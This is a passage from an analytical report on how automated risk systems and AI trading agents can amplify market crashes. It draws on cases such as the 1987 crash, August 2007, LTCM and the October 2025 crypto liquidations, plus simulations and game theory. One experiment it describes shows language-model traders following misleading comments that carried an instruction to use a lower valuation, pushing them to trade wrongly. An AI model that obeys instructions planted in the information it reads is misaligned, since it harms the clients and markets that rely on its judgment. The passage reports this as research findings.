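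The amounts also raise doubts. The formulas required $12 billion of sales by Friday, or about $1.2 billion for every 1% fall in the market. The total was less than half a percent of the value of the shares US households owned. For a loop gain of 0.5, each $1.2 billion of sales would have had to lower the market by half a percent. It's impossible to tell from the CFTC and Task Force figures whether it did, because so many others were selling at the same time.

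Studies written at the time disagreed widely (Grundfest's *October 19*, 1988, is a bibliography of them), but later economists have generally given the loop a large role. Danielsson and colleagues say the widely accepted account centres on feedback from portfolio insurance. Most plausibly, bad news and high prices started the fall, and formula selling made it faster and probably deeper.

### A withdrawn credit line

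The same loop can arise without a market price. Many companies rely on a credit line, an agreement that lets them borrow up to a set amount when they need cash. If a bank's software calculates that a company has become too risky and cancels the unused part of its line, the company may be unable to pay its staff or suppliers. The cancellation can then cause the default that the software was designed to avoid.

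Suppose a furniture maker has a $5 million credit line and has borrowed $3 million of it. The bank's software puts the chance of default at 6%, and in a default the bank would lose half of what the company owed. If the line stays open and the company borrows the rest, the expected loss is 6% × 50% × $5 million, or $150,000. Cancelling the unused $2 million reduces the amount at risk to $3 million. But if the company needed that money for wages and its chance of default rises to 20%, the expected loss becomes 20% × 50% × $3 million, or $300,000. Cancelling reduces the expected loss only if the chance of default stays below 10%.

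A small seller has little effect on a market price, but even a small bank can make a company default by refusing to lend if it is the company's only source of cash. A company with several willing lenders may be barely affected. The damage from a default is also harder to reverse than a fall in price, since a bond price can recover in days but a company that has closed its factory may never reopen.

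Credit cuts can also spread through the economy. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* presents a model in which banks under a value-at-risk rule add an extra charge for the risk of lending, which varies over the business cycle. When banks supply less credit in a downturn, businesses invest less, which makes the original shock worse. In some circumstances, though, the rule softens the effect of defaults on banks' balance sheets. Danielsson and colleagues likewise warn that financial firms may cut lending by more than the state of the economy justifies. Neither argument links particular defaults to withdrawn credit lines, so we cannot tell from them how often a withdrawn line causes a default.

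A bank could easily miss the problem in its own records. If the furniture maker defaulted after losing its credit line, the software would appear to have made a correct prediction. To learn whether its cancellations prevent losses or cause them, a bank would have to leave some flagged credit lines open and compare those borrowers with the ones whose credit it canceled.

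## What happens when many firms' systems react alike

A small firm can often sell without noticing its own effect on the price. But suppose ten firms, each a tenth the size of the borrowing firm in the previous section, own the same bonds and enforce the same limit. After a 1% fall, each sells 0.9. Together they sell 9, which lowers the price by another 0.45%, as much as the one large firm's sale did.

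Premise 3 is that cutting an exposure at once still saves a firm more than it costs when other firms do the same. In this example, each firm's own sale lowers the price by less than 0.05%, so each firm would record only a small cost from selling. The other nine firms cause nine tenths of the extra fall. A firm that refused to sell would gain little, because the price would fall nearly as far and the firm would have a larger holding. Selling is sensible for each firm, but if the price later recovers, all ten would have done better to wait.

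### Where the likeness comes from

Firms' systems can react alike because they use the same data and risk formulas. The volatility estimate in the previous section gave the latest price change a 6% weight, a setting that J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s and many risk models still use. Two banks that feed the same closing prices into that formula get the same estimate on the same evening, even without coordinating.

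A newer source of similarity is the foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own applications. Agents at competing firms could misread a news report in the same way because they rely on the same model. Three providers received 88% of what companies spent on access to such models in 2025, according to market figures that Kohli cites.

Automatic triggers can also match. A volatility target cuts holdings when measured price swings rise and restores them when swings fall. In a common version, a fund keeps this share of its normal holding:

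share kept = target volatility / measured volatility, up to a maximum of 100%

A fund with a 10% volatility target sells half its position if measured volatility rises from 10% to 20%. Investors run up to $2 trillion under some form of volatility management, according to an estimate in Kohli. Two funds with the same target would sell together even if they used different data suppliers and different AI models.

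The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, a bank that switches to another AI provider still has the same drawdown rule. Similar systems also do little harm unless the firms hold the same assets, or assets whose prices depend on the same traders.

### The quant funds of August 2007

Similar positions caused heavy losses long before firms had AI agents. Quantitative equity funds use statistical formulas to pick shares, buying those rated as cheap and betting against those rated as expensive, so that moves in the whole market should roughly cancel out. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful such funds lost more than their managers had thought possible.

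The best-known reconstruction is by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They ran a simple version of the funds' strategy on historical prices. It lost money for three days in a row and recovered much of it on the fourth. They inferred that someone had quickly closed one or more large portfolios, perhaps to meet a margin call or to reduce risk. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares that similar funds own and buying back the ones they have bet against, so those funds lose on both. The losses then triggered other funds' own rules for limiting losses and reducing debt, which led to more of the same trades. Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so this account remains an inference.

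The funds were competitors with secret formulas, and each could have believed that its portfolio was unusual. Their rebound is evidence against premise 3, because a system that sold on the third day would have locked in a loss that holding on would have mostly reversed by the end of the fourth. Still, a fund that had borrowed heavily might not have survived until the rebound.

There is little comparable evidence on firms that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) includes a preliminary test on the quarterly returns of institutions that disclose using it. If these institutions unwound similar positions at different speeds, their returns should spread apart in turbulent periods. The spread in those periods was 1.08 times its calm level, a difference that chance could easily produce. Quarterly returns are poorly suited to this test, because they would also have hidden most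 of what happened in August 2007.

### Whether AI models trade alike

Lo also worked on a direct test of language models, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the price gap, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

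The remainders moved together, and did so more closely in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. A pair's average score explained roughly half of the variation in how closely the two models agreed. Whether the same company had made both models did not predict agreement. If this holds more widely, a bank that chooses a different supplier from its rivals gains less independence than it might expect, especially if they all choose the best model they can get.

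Averaging over many models removes only part of the shared behaviour. If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but ρσ² remains. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below about 0.010 however many models it included.

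These findings are suggestive at most. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so they are not independent, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. Most of the models were small or cheap versions. The remainders also include reasonable responses to the trend and to analysts' views, so better models may agree partly because they respond correctly to the same scenario.

Trading systems that react alike can make prices more accurate, but they can also make them much less accurate when they all see the same misleading information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimated value was 25–30%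 too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times those with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The misleading comments also included an instruction to use the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow bad instructions. It still shows that agreement among the traders can correct prices or distort them, depending on whether the shared information is true.

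### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general version of this point. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their basic model, each agent's loss is the sum of two parts: a common loss of size M, which strikes every agent at once with probability p, and an individual loss that averages μ. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes. If τ is 95%, these are the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

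Mp / (1 − τ) + μ

as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ. The number of agents does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a fault in a shared model costs every agent $100,000 in 1% of months, and each agent's own mistakes cost an average of $1,000 a month. The average monthly loss is $2,000 per agent. But in the worst 5% of months, the loss per agent averages $21,000, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. If each agent instead had its own fault of the same size and frequency, at unrelated times, the average loss across a very large group would be close to $2,000 in almost every month.

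The mathematics is sound, but the assumption almost guarantees the conclusion, since a loss that hits everyone cannot average out. The size and frequency of such faults in real models have to be measured, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are only illustrative. They recommend limiting dependence on any one foundation model in advance.

Another of their theorems shows that this remedy may be too narrow. It assumes that every agent runs a different model and makes independent mistakes, but also reacts to the others. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, the average loss across the group becomes μ / (1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.8 under stress, the average loss rises from 1.25μ to 5μ for every agent at the same time.

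Automated risk systems can react to one another in this way without communicating, because each one's sales change the price that the others measure. According to Nagaraj and Lee, splitting the agents into many groups removes this kind of common risk if each group reacts only within itself and the groups come under stress at different times. That is hard to arrange in a market where every seller sees the same price.

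### A simulation of AI advisers

A shared model and shared triggers are both plausible dangers, and a preprint by Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, describes a simulation that includes both. The simulated AI agents manage portfolios for individual clients, unlike the systems a bank's risk desk might use. Such agents do not yet manage enough money for anyone to test the idea on real trading data.

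The simulated market consists of shares in 20 large US companies. Kohli generated its underlying price moves by joining blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, with an average block length of 20 days. This keeps some features of real markets, such as the tendency of shares to fall together in a crisis. The agents' trades also change prices, following the square-root law described in the previous section. That effect fades by 5% a day as other investors come in.

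Every client has an agent, which forms views on the 20 shares each day by combining an opinion common to all AI models, one specific to its model provider, one specific to the client, and recent returns. It revises the client's portfolio only when the client talks to it, which clients do more often after large market moves. The risk checks run every day regardless, and the agents trade immediately. Half of the agents have a volatility target, and 30% have a drawdown rule that halves the client's exposure after a 15% loss.

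Kohli took the providers' market shares from usage data for September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. The overlap between different providers' models, 0.48, comes from a small experiment by Ross and colleagues, so this part of the simulation is only as reliable as that experiment.

In the study's main result, when agents managed 1% of the market, their own trades pushed the share index down by at least 62 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That figure rose to 141 when they managed 5% of the market and 216 at 15%. Doubling the agents' share increased it by a little under 40%, so the damage grew steadily, with no sudden jump. Each figure averages only three simulated runs, and another set of runs in the same study gives 195 basis points instead of 141 at 5%, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single value.

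Kohli compared this with an older kind of automated adviser that held identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, with reviews spread over the month. The AI agents caused 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail selling as the older adviser. At a 5% share the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true figure could be close to 1. It makes sense that the older adviser caused less tail selling, since reviewing clients on different days stops them from all selling at once.

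A supervisor who looked only at ordinary volatility would have missed the problem, because yearly index volatility only rose from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

### More model providers or different triggers

Because the agents depended on so few AI models, their views were much less varied than their number suggests. In Kohli's model, the average correlation between two agents' views is

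(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

where h is the share of each view that is specific to the client, c is the overlap between providers, and H measures how concentrated the providers are (the sum of their squared market shares). With h at 0.4, c at 0.48 and H at 0.66, the correlation is 0.49. Dividing 1 by that gives about two, so millions of agents would hold views as varied as those of two independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equally small providers would raise this only to 3.5.

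Surprisingly, the concentration of providers did not increase market-wide selling. Most of the agents' views were about which shares to prefer, so an agent with a negative view of one company sold its shares and bought another's. This led to crowding in particular shares but little market-wide selling. The triggers caused most market-wide selling because they made agents reduce all their holdings at the same time.

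Kohli tested several remedies with agents at 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in tail selling |
|---|---|
| Spread clients over ten equal model providers | No change (±5%) |
| Make 80% of each view specific to the client | +6% (±3) |
| Carry out each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Give clients' risk rules different settings | −52% (±6) |
| Cap agents' trading at 10% of daily volume once it reaches 20% | −35% (±4) |
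| Five-day trading, different settings and the cap together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, partly because slower trading moves prices less. With all three measures in place, the cap, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, applied on only 0.7% of days because the other two had already prevented most of the rushes. When Kohli changed the model's other assumptions one at a time, the combination still reduced tail selling by 59% to 70%.

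Volatility targets and drawdown rules need different treatment. In a market where every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings reduced tail selling by 65%, but spreading trades over five days reduced it by only 19%. Slower trading can't help much when every agent measures the triggering turbulence in the same way. With drawdown rules alone, slower trading reduced tail selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients already held different amounts of shares, so they reached the 15% loss that triggers the rule on different days.

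Having more providers did limit the fall in the index when one of them failed. Kohli gave agents falsely pessimistic views for five days. The error lowered the index by up to 105 basis points when it affected a provider serving 80% of the agents, and by 19 basis points when it affected one of ten equal providers. When it affected every provider at once, the index fell by over 120 basis points, however many providers there were.

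That largely reconciles Kohli with Nagaraj and Lee. A fault in one widely used model causes a common loss, and spreading agents over more models makes that loss smaller. Spreading them doesn't help if they all sell at a 15% loss, whatever model they run. The finding that providers don't matter for market-wide selling also depends on AI views mostly favouring some shares over others. If a dominant model wrongly rated all shares as too risky, the result would be more like that of Kohli's faulty provider.

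Kohli also measured how well a supervisor could predict tail selling in 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen features. An index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later tail selling in markets kept aside for testing. The concentration of model providers explained none of it. No single firm can see everyone's total trading, so Kohli proposes that firms contribute encrypted totals to a shared calculation that keeps each client's trades private.

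### Replays of past crises

Kohli also replayed the real price moves of seven stressful periods with agents managing 10% of the market. The first column of figures shows the largest fall in the 20 shares without agents. The other columns show how many basis points the agents added to that fall, with and without the combined measures. A negative number means the fall was smaller with agents.

| Period | Fall without agents | Added by agents | Added with the combined measures |
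|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 253 | 67 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | 109 | −38 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −148 | −111 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 178 | 31 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | 88 | 6 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 858 | 252 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −15 | −15 |

The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of early 2020. In 2008 they pushed prices down by as much as 604 basis points at one stage, but they made the final low slightly less deep because they sold early and bought again when volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. Automatic selling therefore made some of the 2008 decline happen earlier instead of adding to it. The results for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

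These replays assume everyone else would have traded as they did in reality. Professional traders who noticed that many agents were about to sell might have bought at the low prices, or sold first and made the fall worse, as some did in 1987. The model contains neither group. In one variation, Kohli made other investors withdraw more sharply during stress, and one of three simulated markets collapsed completely.

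It isn't clear whether banks' own systems would do better or worse than these client agents. Unlike Kohli's clients, banks and hedge funds borrow, which forces them to sell more after the same fall in prices. Banks also hold bonds and loans that are harder to sell than shares in large companies. On the other hand, limits vary between banks, while the simulation's rules were uniform. The study is reasonable evidence that identical triggers matter more than identical AI models for market-wide selling, but its percentages are not reliable estimates for banks.

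### The advantage of selling first

Even firms with different triggers may sell together if each expects the others to sell. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. When a shock hits, each investor can sell or stay invested. Selling becomes more attractive as more investors sell, and early sellers get better prices.

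In this example with made-up numbers, two funds own the same bonds, and a shock has just hit the market. Each cell shows what one fund ends up with.

| This fund's choice | If the other fund stays | If the other fund sells |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 80 |
| Sell | 95 | 95 if it sells first, 85 if second |

Both funds do best if both stay. But if they are equally fast, a fund that sells when the other does gets 90 on average, so staying pays only if the other fund is more than two-thirds likely to stay. A fund that is certain to be faster can always get 95 by selling, so staying pays only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will stay. The speed its owners bought for protection has therefore made the fund more willing to sell. If the slower fund knows this, it also has more reason to fear a run.

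Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems act quickly and rely on common data. In their model, runs happen under a wider range of conditions as AI investors' share of the market grows. This result comes from theory, not from data on past crises.

In *AI and Financial Stability*, a talk at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Danielsson (2025) says the individual investor's best policy is to work out what the majority will do and do it first. That means staying in the market or even buying if the shock is mild, but selling at once into a falling market if survival is at stake. So fast AI systems might end a small scare sooner than people would, because they would buy while others were still deciding.

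Similar systems could also help here. If both funds in the example used the same system and knew it, each could expect the other to make the same choice. Each would then get 100 by staying and 90 by selling. However, real firms can't inspect one another's systems, and each designs its own to protect itself.

### When creditors agreed to wait

In 1998 a group of banks avoided such a run by agreement. Long-Term Capital Management was a US hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between similar bonds and other assets. It lost most of its capital after Russia defaulted on part of its debt that August. If the fund had failed, its trading partners would have had the right to end their contracts and sell the collateral, and the first to sell would have gotten the best prices. Many of them also held similar positions, so a rush to sell would have reduced both what they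 received for the collateral and the value of their own holdings.

In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main creditors together. Fourteen of them put about $3.6 billion into the fund for a 90% stake. They then reduced its positions gradually, recovered their money, and closed it in early 2000. No one can know how much a rush to sell would have cost, but the creditors evidently expected it to cost more than they were putting at risk.

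The agreement was possible because the creditors were few enough to meet in one room, had a few days to talk, and still held their claims. A bank whose software had closed every contract at the first sign of trouble would have had none left that it could agree to keep open, and its sales would have given the other creditors a reason to sell too.

Human discretion makes it possible for firms to agree to delay selling, but doesn't make it likely. In March 2021, Archegos asked its banks to hold off while it sold its positions in an orderly way, and they would not commit to it.

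Programmers could build in a pause that starts when a central bank asks for one. Each firm would have to trust that its rivals' systems had the same pause and that nobody had switched it off. Someone would also have to define in advance which situations call for waiting, whereas the creditors in 1998 could decide after seeing the fund's books.

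## The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, software at crypto exchanges closed billions of dollars of customers' positions in under an hour without anyone's approval. The creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, by contrast, had a few days to talk. The October liquidation was the largest in crypto's history and appears to be the largest documented case of risk systems unwinding positions on their own.

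Most of the positions were perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. Long positions gain when the price rises, and short positions gain when it falls. Traders on both sides put up collateral worth only a fraction of their position. Every long has a matching short, so the exchange can pay the winners in full only if the losers can cover their losses. An exchange whose customers keep control of their own coins often can't recover a debt later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that such an exchange needs rules that settle losses immediately.

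### From a collateral shortfall to other people's positions

The steps differ slightly between exchanges. Hyperliquid, which records its trades on a public blockchain, publishes its rules. In *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*, Marziano reconstructed further details from the exchange's software.

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 long position, the largest the exchange allows for that collateral. The liquidation engine acts when the trader's equity falls below half the collateral that a new position of that size would need, which happens here after the price drops about 5.3%. The engine then tries to sell the position in the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell.

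If there are too few buyers and the price keeps dropping, a backstop fund takes over the position. At Hyperliquid this fund is a pool of other users' deposits, and it takes over when equity falls below two thirds of the first threshold, after a price drop of about 6.9%. A 10% drop wipes out the trader's $1,000. If the price drops 12% before anyone has closed the position, the loss exceeds the trader's collateral by $200.

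The last resort is auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes a bankrupt trader's long position by closing a profitable trader's short, even though the profitable trader has broken no rule and owes nothing. Hyperliquid's software checks whether this is necessary after every block (a batch of transactions). In the test version that Marziano examined, the software left most positions alone until the total shortfall reached $5 million, but for some coins it started immediately.

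The software ranks the winning traders by

score = (size of position / account value) × (profit / size of position when opened)

and closes positions from the top of the list until it has closed enough. The first ratio is the trader's current leverage and the second is the percentage profit. Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, estimates that exchanges using this kind of ranking handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures.

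### How the day unfolded

The main times come from Chitra, the crypto data company Amberdata, and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), a study of Hyperliquid's public trading records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:57 | The US announces new tariffs, and prices begin to slide |
| 20:50 | The rapid liquidations begin |
| 21:15 | In the peak minute, exchanges liquidate $3.21 billion |
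| 21:16–21:27 | Hyperliquid uses auto-deleveraging repeatedly |
| 21:19 | In Hyperliquid's worst minute, its software force-sells $641 million, of which the backstop fund takes $576 million |
| 21:27 | Offers to buy bitcoin futures within 0.5% of the market price fall to $170,000, from $54 million that afternoon |
| 21:30 | The fastest phase ends, after $6.93 billion of liquidations in 40 minutes |

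Traders had bet heavily on rising prices, and these bets made up 84% of the liquidations in Amberdata's count. Some traders had also pledged collateral that lost value in the crash. USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, traded at around 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance's software marked the collateral down and liquidated accounts that would have stayed solvent at other exchanges' prices, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

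Bitcoin fell as much as 15% during the day, while UNI, a smaller coin with fewer buyers, fell as much as 70%. The market also took weeks to recover. *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade* (Lim, 2026) tracked five Hyperliquid contracts for 23 days. The gap between buying and selling prices returned almost to normal, but on four contracts the amount on offer at the best prices was still only 66% to 79% of its earlier level.

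### Why the totals differ

By most accounts, exchanges liquidated about $19 billion in 24 hours. The data service CoinGlass counted $19.2 billion, over $9 billion more than in the next largest event, according to Blockworks. Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion, but over 14 hours and on nine exchanges.

The shorter period explains only part of the gap. In the last five and a half hours of Amberdata's count, exchanges were liquidating about $0.37 billion an hour. Ten more hours at that rate would bring the total to less than $14 billion. The rest of the gap must come from differences in which exchanges each service covers and what it counts as a liquidation.

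*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance has stopped publishing detailed liquidation records, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Some totals may also include winning positions that exchanges closed through auto-deleveraging. Longs made up only 59% of liquidations on Binance but more than 90% on other exchanges. 10x Research's *Did Binance Just Socialize Hundreds of Millions in Losses* (2025) took this as a sign that Binance had closed many profitable shorts, which is plausible but which nobody outside Binance can check.

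All these totals measure the size of the positions, not the money traders lost. Liquidating the $10,000 position in the example would add $10,000 to the total but cost the trader at most $1,000.

### A hedge that disappears

Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange by moving risk to other traders. Suppose a trader is long 1,000 coins on one exchange and short 1,000 of the same coin on another, having opened both positions at $100. Whatever the price does, the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. If the price falls to $70, the long has lost $30,000 and the short has gained $30,000. The second exchange then closes the short at $70 to cover someone else's bankruptcy, which leaves the trader with an unhedged long position.

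| Price afterwards | Result on the long | Total if the short had stayed open | Total after the exchange closes the short |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$50,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| $70 | −$30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $90 | −$10,000 | $0 | +$20,000 |

The trader has kept the profit on the short but now holds an unhedged bet on a crashing coin. If the trader had put up $40,000 as collateral for the long, losses would use up that money when the coin fell to $60, and the first exchange would start selling the position before then. The trader could prevent this by moving money over from the second exchange in time, but FTI Consulting reports that frozen exchange interfaces stopped some traders from doing so that day. When one exchange closes a trader's position to rescue itself, it can therefore cause a forced sale at another.

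The ranking formula can put such a trader ahead of someone who is taking far more risk. Suppose the hedger had deposited $25,000 for the short. At $70, the position is worth $70,000 and the account $55,000, so leverage is about 1.3. With a 30% profit, the hedger's score is 0.38. A speculator who shorted 1,000 coins at $75 with a $7,500 deposit has leverage of 5.6 and a profit of 6.7%, for a score of 0.37, so the exchange would close the hedger's position first. Blockworks quotes a complaint that even someone with leverage of 1.2 could have lost a whole position.

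*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) examines which positions an exchange should close to minimize its own expected future losses. Its rule for a single coin is to reduce the most leveraged accounts first, bringing them down to the same leverage, until the exchange has closed enough. If the exchange in the example had to close 500 coins of shorts, this rule would halve the speculator's position, cutting leverage from 5.6 to 2.8, and leave the hedger's position unchanged. The existing formula would close all 500 from the hedger's position.

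Campbell and colleagues applied their method to Hyperliquid's data from 10 October and found that it gave lower expected losses than the exchange's actual choices. Hyperliquid tended to close accounts completely, with little regard for their leverage. But their method, like Hyperliquid's, protects the exchange rather than the trader. A hedger with high leverage would still be among the first to lose a position, because the exchange has no record of what the trader holds elsewhere.

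### Whether Hyperliquid closed too much

Tarun Chitra runs Gauntlet, a company that models risk for crypto platforms. In work first published in December 2025, he argues that no auto-deleveraging rule can guarantee an exchange's solvency, its long-term revenue and fairness to traders all at once.

Suppose an exchange must take $20 million from three traders with profits of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. A rule that starts with the largest winner leaves that trader with $30 million and takes nothing from the others. A proportional rule takes a fifth from each and leaves the largest winner with $40 million. Chitra proves that starting at the top is always the worst method for the biggest winner. In his model, it restores solvency faster than proportional cuts, but it is less fair and drives away more of the customers who pay the most in fees. If the exchange takes nothing from the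 winners, it has to bear the loss itself.

The argument depends on losses in a crash being much larger than the fees an exchange can set aside. That was true on 10 October, when bankrupt traders' deficits on Hyperliquid came to about $100 million. Chitra estimates that the exchange could have spared at most $250,000 from its fees during the event. An exchange with a large reserve or much lower leverage limits would face the same conflict less often.

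The evidence on revenue is weaker. Hyperliquid's open interest, the total value of open positions, was nearly 50% lower at the end of November, and some traders blamed auto-deleveraging. Chitra notes that Binance had recovered by then. But FTI Consulting found that open interest in late December was more than 40% below its October high, so other causes may explain much of Hyperliquid's decline.

Chitra also used Hyperliquid's public data to estimate how much the exchange took from the winners. The exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and its records contain 34,983 auto-deleveraging trades across 19,337 accounts. He compared each winner's account with what it would have been worth if the short had stayed open and prices had followed the same path. By this measure, auto-deleveraging removed $60.1 million of profit, but covering the shortfall required only $15.1 million.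 The exchange therefore took $45.0 million more than it needed, or up to $51.7 million if he valued the accounts a few seconds later.

Chitra also gives a much larger figure of $653.6 million. In his summary, he describes it as the value of positions closed that corresponds to the excess, but in his detailed results he calls it a theoretical estimate of how far a simplified version of the ranking rule would overshoot. The figure is measured in account equity, which includes traders' deposits as well as their profits, and it does not represent money that winners lost. Winners held about $6.66 of equity for every dollar of profit, so the figure converts to $98 million of profit, which still doesn't match the smaller estimate. In an earlier version of the study, Chitra applied the losses to traders' whole equity. He changed this after critics pointed out that auto-deleveraging takes profits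 but not deposits.

The $45 million estimate also has a weakness. Without auto-deleveraging, Hyperliquid might have had to sell the bankrupt positions into an almost empty order book. Prices would probably have fallen further, increasing both the winners' profits and the losses someone had to cover.

Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's founder, replied, "Those who can, do. Those who can't, fud". "Fud" is crypto slang for spreading fear. According to Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, he disputed Chitra's account of how auto-deleveraging relates to the backstop fund but did not directly answer the claim that the exchange had taken too much. He had earlier argued that auto-deleveraging made users hundreds of millions of dollars overall by closing their shorts at good prices. He also said the company was researching whether a more complex method was worthwhile.

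Yan's view has some support from Jia and colleagues, cited by Campbell and colleagues, who analyzed the blockchain records and found that the exchange had closed shorts near the bottom of the market, so their owners did well. Results still varied among traders because the exchange closed positions in several waves. Chitra and Yan could both be right, since Chitra measured profits within seconds and Yan looked back after prices had recovered. But the recovery was luck. In the hedging example, losing the short at $70 turns out well if the price then rises to $90 and badly if it falls to $50, and the software could not predict which would happen.

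### How much of the crash fed on itself

Amberdata describes the crash as self-reinforcing, but the feedback Garcia Seuma measured on Hyperliquid was far too weak to run away. Each dollar of forced selling triggered only about 10 to 20 cents more, which is a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. Runaway selling would require a gain of at least 1.

Between 20:50 and 21:20, every $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, and every 1% fall forced about $59 million of new sales. So $100 million of sales led to roughly $20 million more, a gain of 0.2. A feedback loop with that gain makes the original fall only a quarter larger.

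The timing also fits one large shock better than a long chain reaction. About 88% of the forced selling came in the first 30 minutes, as the falling price reached one group of heavily leveraged traders after another. After 22:10, each dollar of forced selling moved the price about 70 times as much as it had in the first half hour, because few buyers were left. But the loop gain fell to 0.03 because there were hardly any positions still to liquidate.

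This is good evidence against a simple runaway process, but the feedback across the whole market may have been stronger. The backstop fund absorbed 63% of Hyperliquid's forced sales, and about 90% in the worst minute, without selling the positions into the order book. This partly explains the low gain. Garcia Seuma predicts a higher gain at exchanges without such a fund but has not tested this.

The measurement also covers only one exchange, Hyperliquid. If forced sales on Binance lowered prices everywhere and so triggered liquidations on Hyperliquid, the study would count those liquidations as the result of an outside shock. Garcia Seuma acknowledges this limit. One of the checks also treats the $644 million that reached the order book in the first half hour as the original shock, and only the $89 million that followed as the reaction. Liquidation engines work in seconds, so many rounds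 of the loop could have taken place within that half hour.

Garcia Seuma also looked for warning signs before seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025. Loop gain estimates, leverage and price impact before a crash all failed to predict its severity.

### What carries over to banks

Software following fixed rules made these decisions, not an AI agent, so we can't learn from the event whether an agent would have chosen better moments to sell.

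Conditions were also far more extreme than in most banking. Some crypto exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with roughly 10 to 15 times for share index futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. At 125 times, a 0.8% fall in price wipes out the trader's collateral. Crypto markets also trade around the clock without the automatic halts common on stock exchanges. A bank usually knows who its clients are and can negotiate with or sue them, so it has less reason to close a position the moment collateral runs short.

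The closest equivalent in traditional finance is a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Some clearing houses can also reduce winners' gains when other protections run out, but people generally manage the process. Human control does not guarantee a better result, and crypto traders could at least read the rules in advance. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange stopped trading and cancelled trades that had already taken place. Campbell and colleagues say this led to lawsuits and lasting damage to confidence in the market.

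The boundary between these markets is also becoming less clear. In July 2026, Hyperliquid's software took minutes to liquidate $59 million of positions in a contract on shares of the chipmaker SK Hynix, according to Allium Research's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026).

A bank could move risk onto its clients much as the exchanges did. If its software ended an airline's fuel-price hedge to reduce the bank's exposure, the airline would pay the full price when fuel became more expensive. The airline might then default on a loan from the same bank, but software that measured only the hedge would record a reduction in risk.

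A bank could make automatic unwinding less harmful with something like the backstop fund. It would set aside capital for a separate desk that took over positions from the software and sold them slowly, so a limit breach would not have to trigger an immediate sale. The desk would lose money if prices kept falling, so the bank would have to decide beforehand how much it could afford to lose.

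## Wrong prices, wrong targets and deliberate triggering

Software that ends an airline's fuel hedge and records a reduction in risk is measuring the wrong thing. Premise 4 assumes that the system has accurate information and protects the right quantity. The feedback loops in earlier sections needed a large holding or many sellers, but premise 4 can fail at a single firm even when the rest of the market is calm.

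### Oil below zero

On 20 April 2020, the price of the main US oil futures contract fell below zero and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The contract was about to expire, storage was scarce, and traders were paying others to take the oil. Customers of Interactive Brokers, a US online broker, owned two related contracts that settled in cash at the same price.

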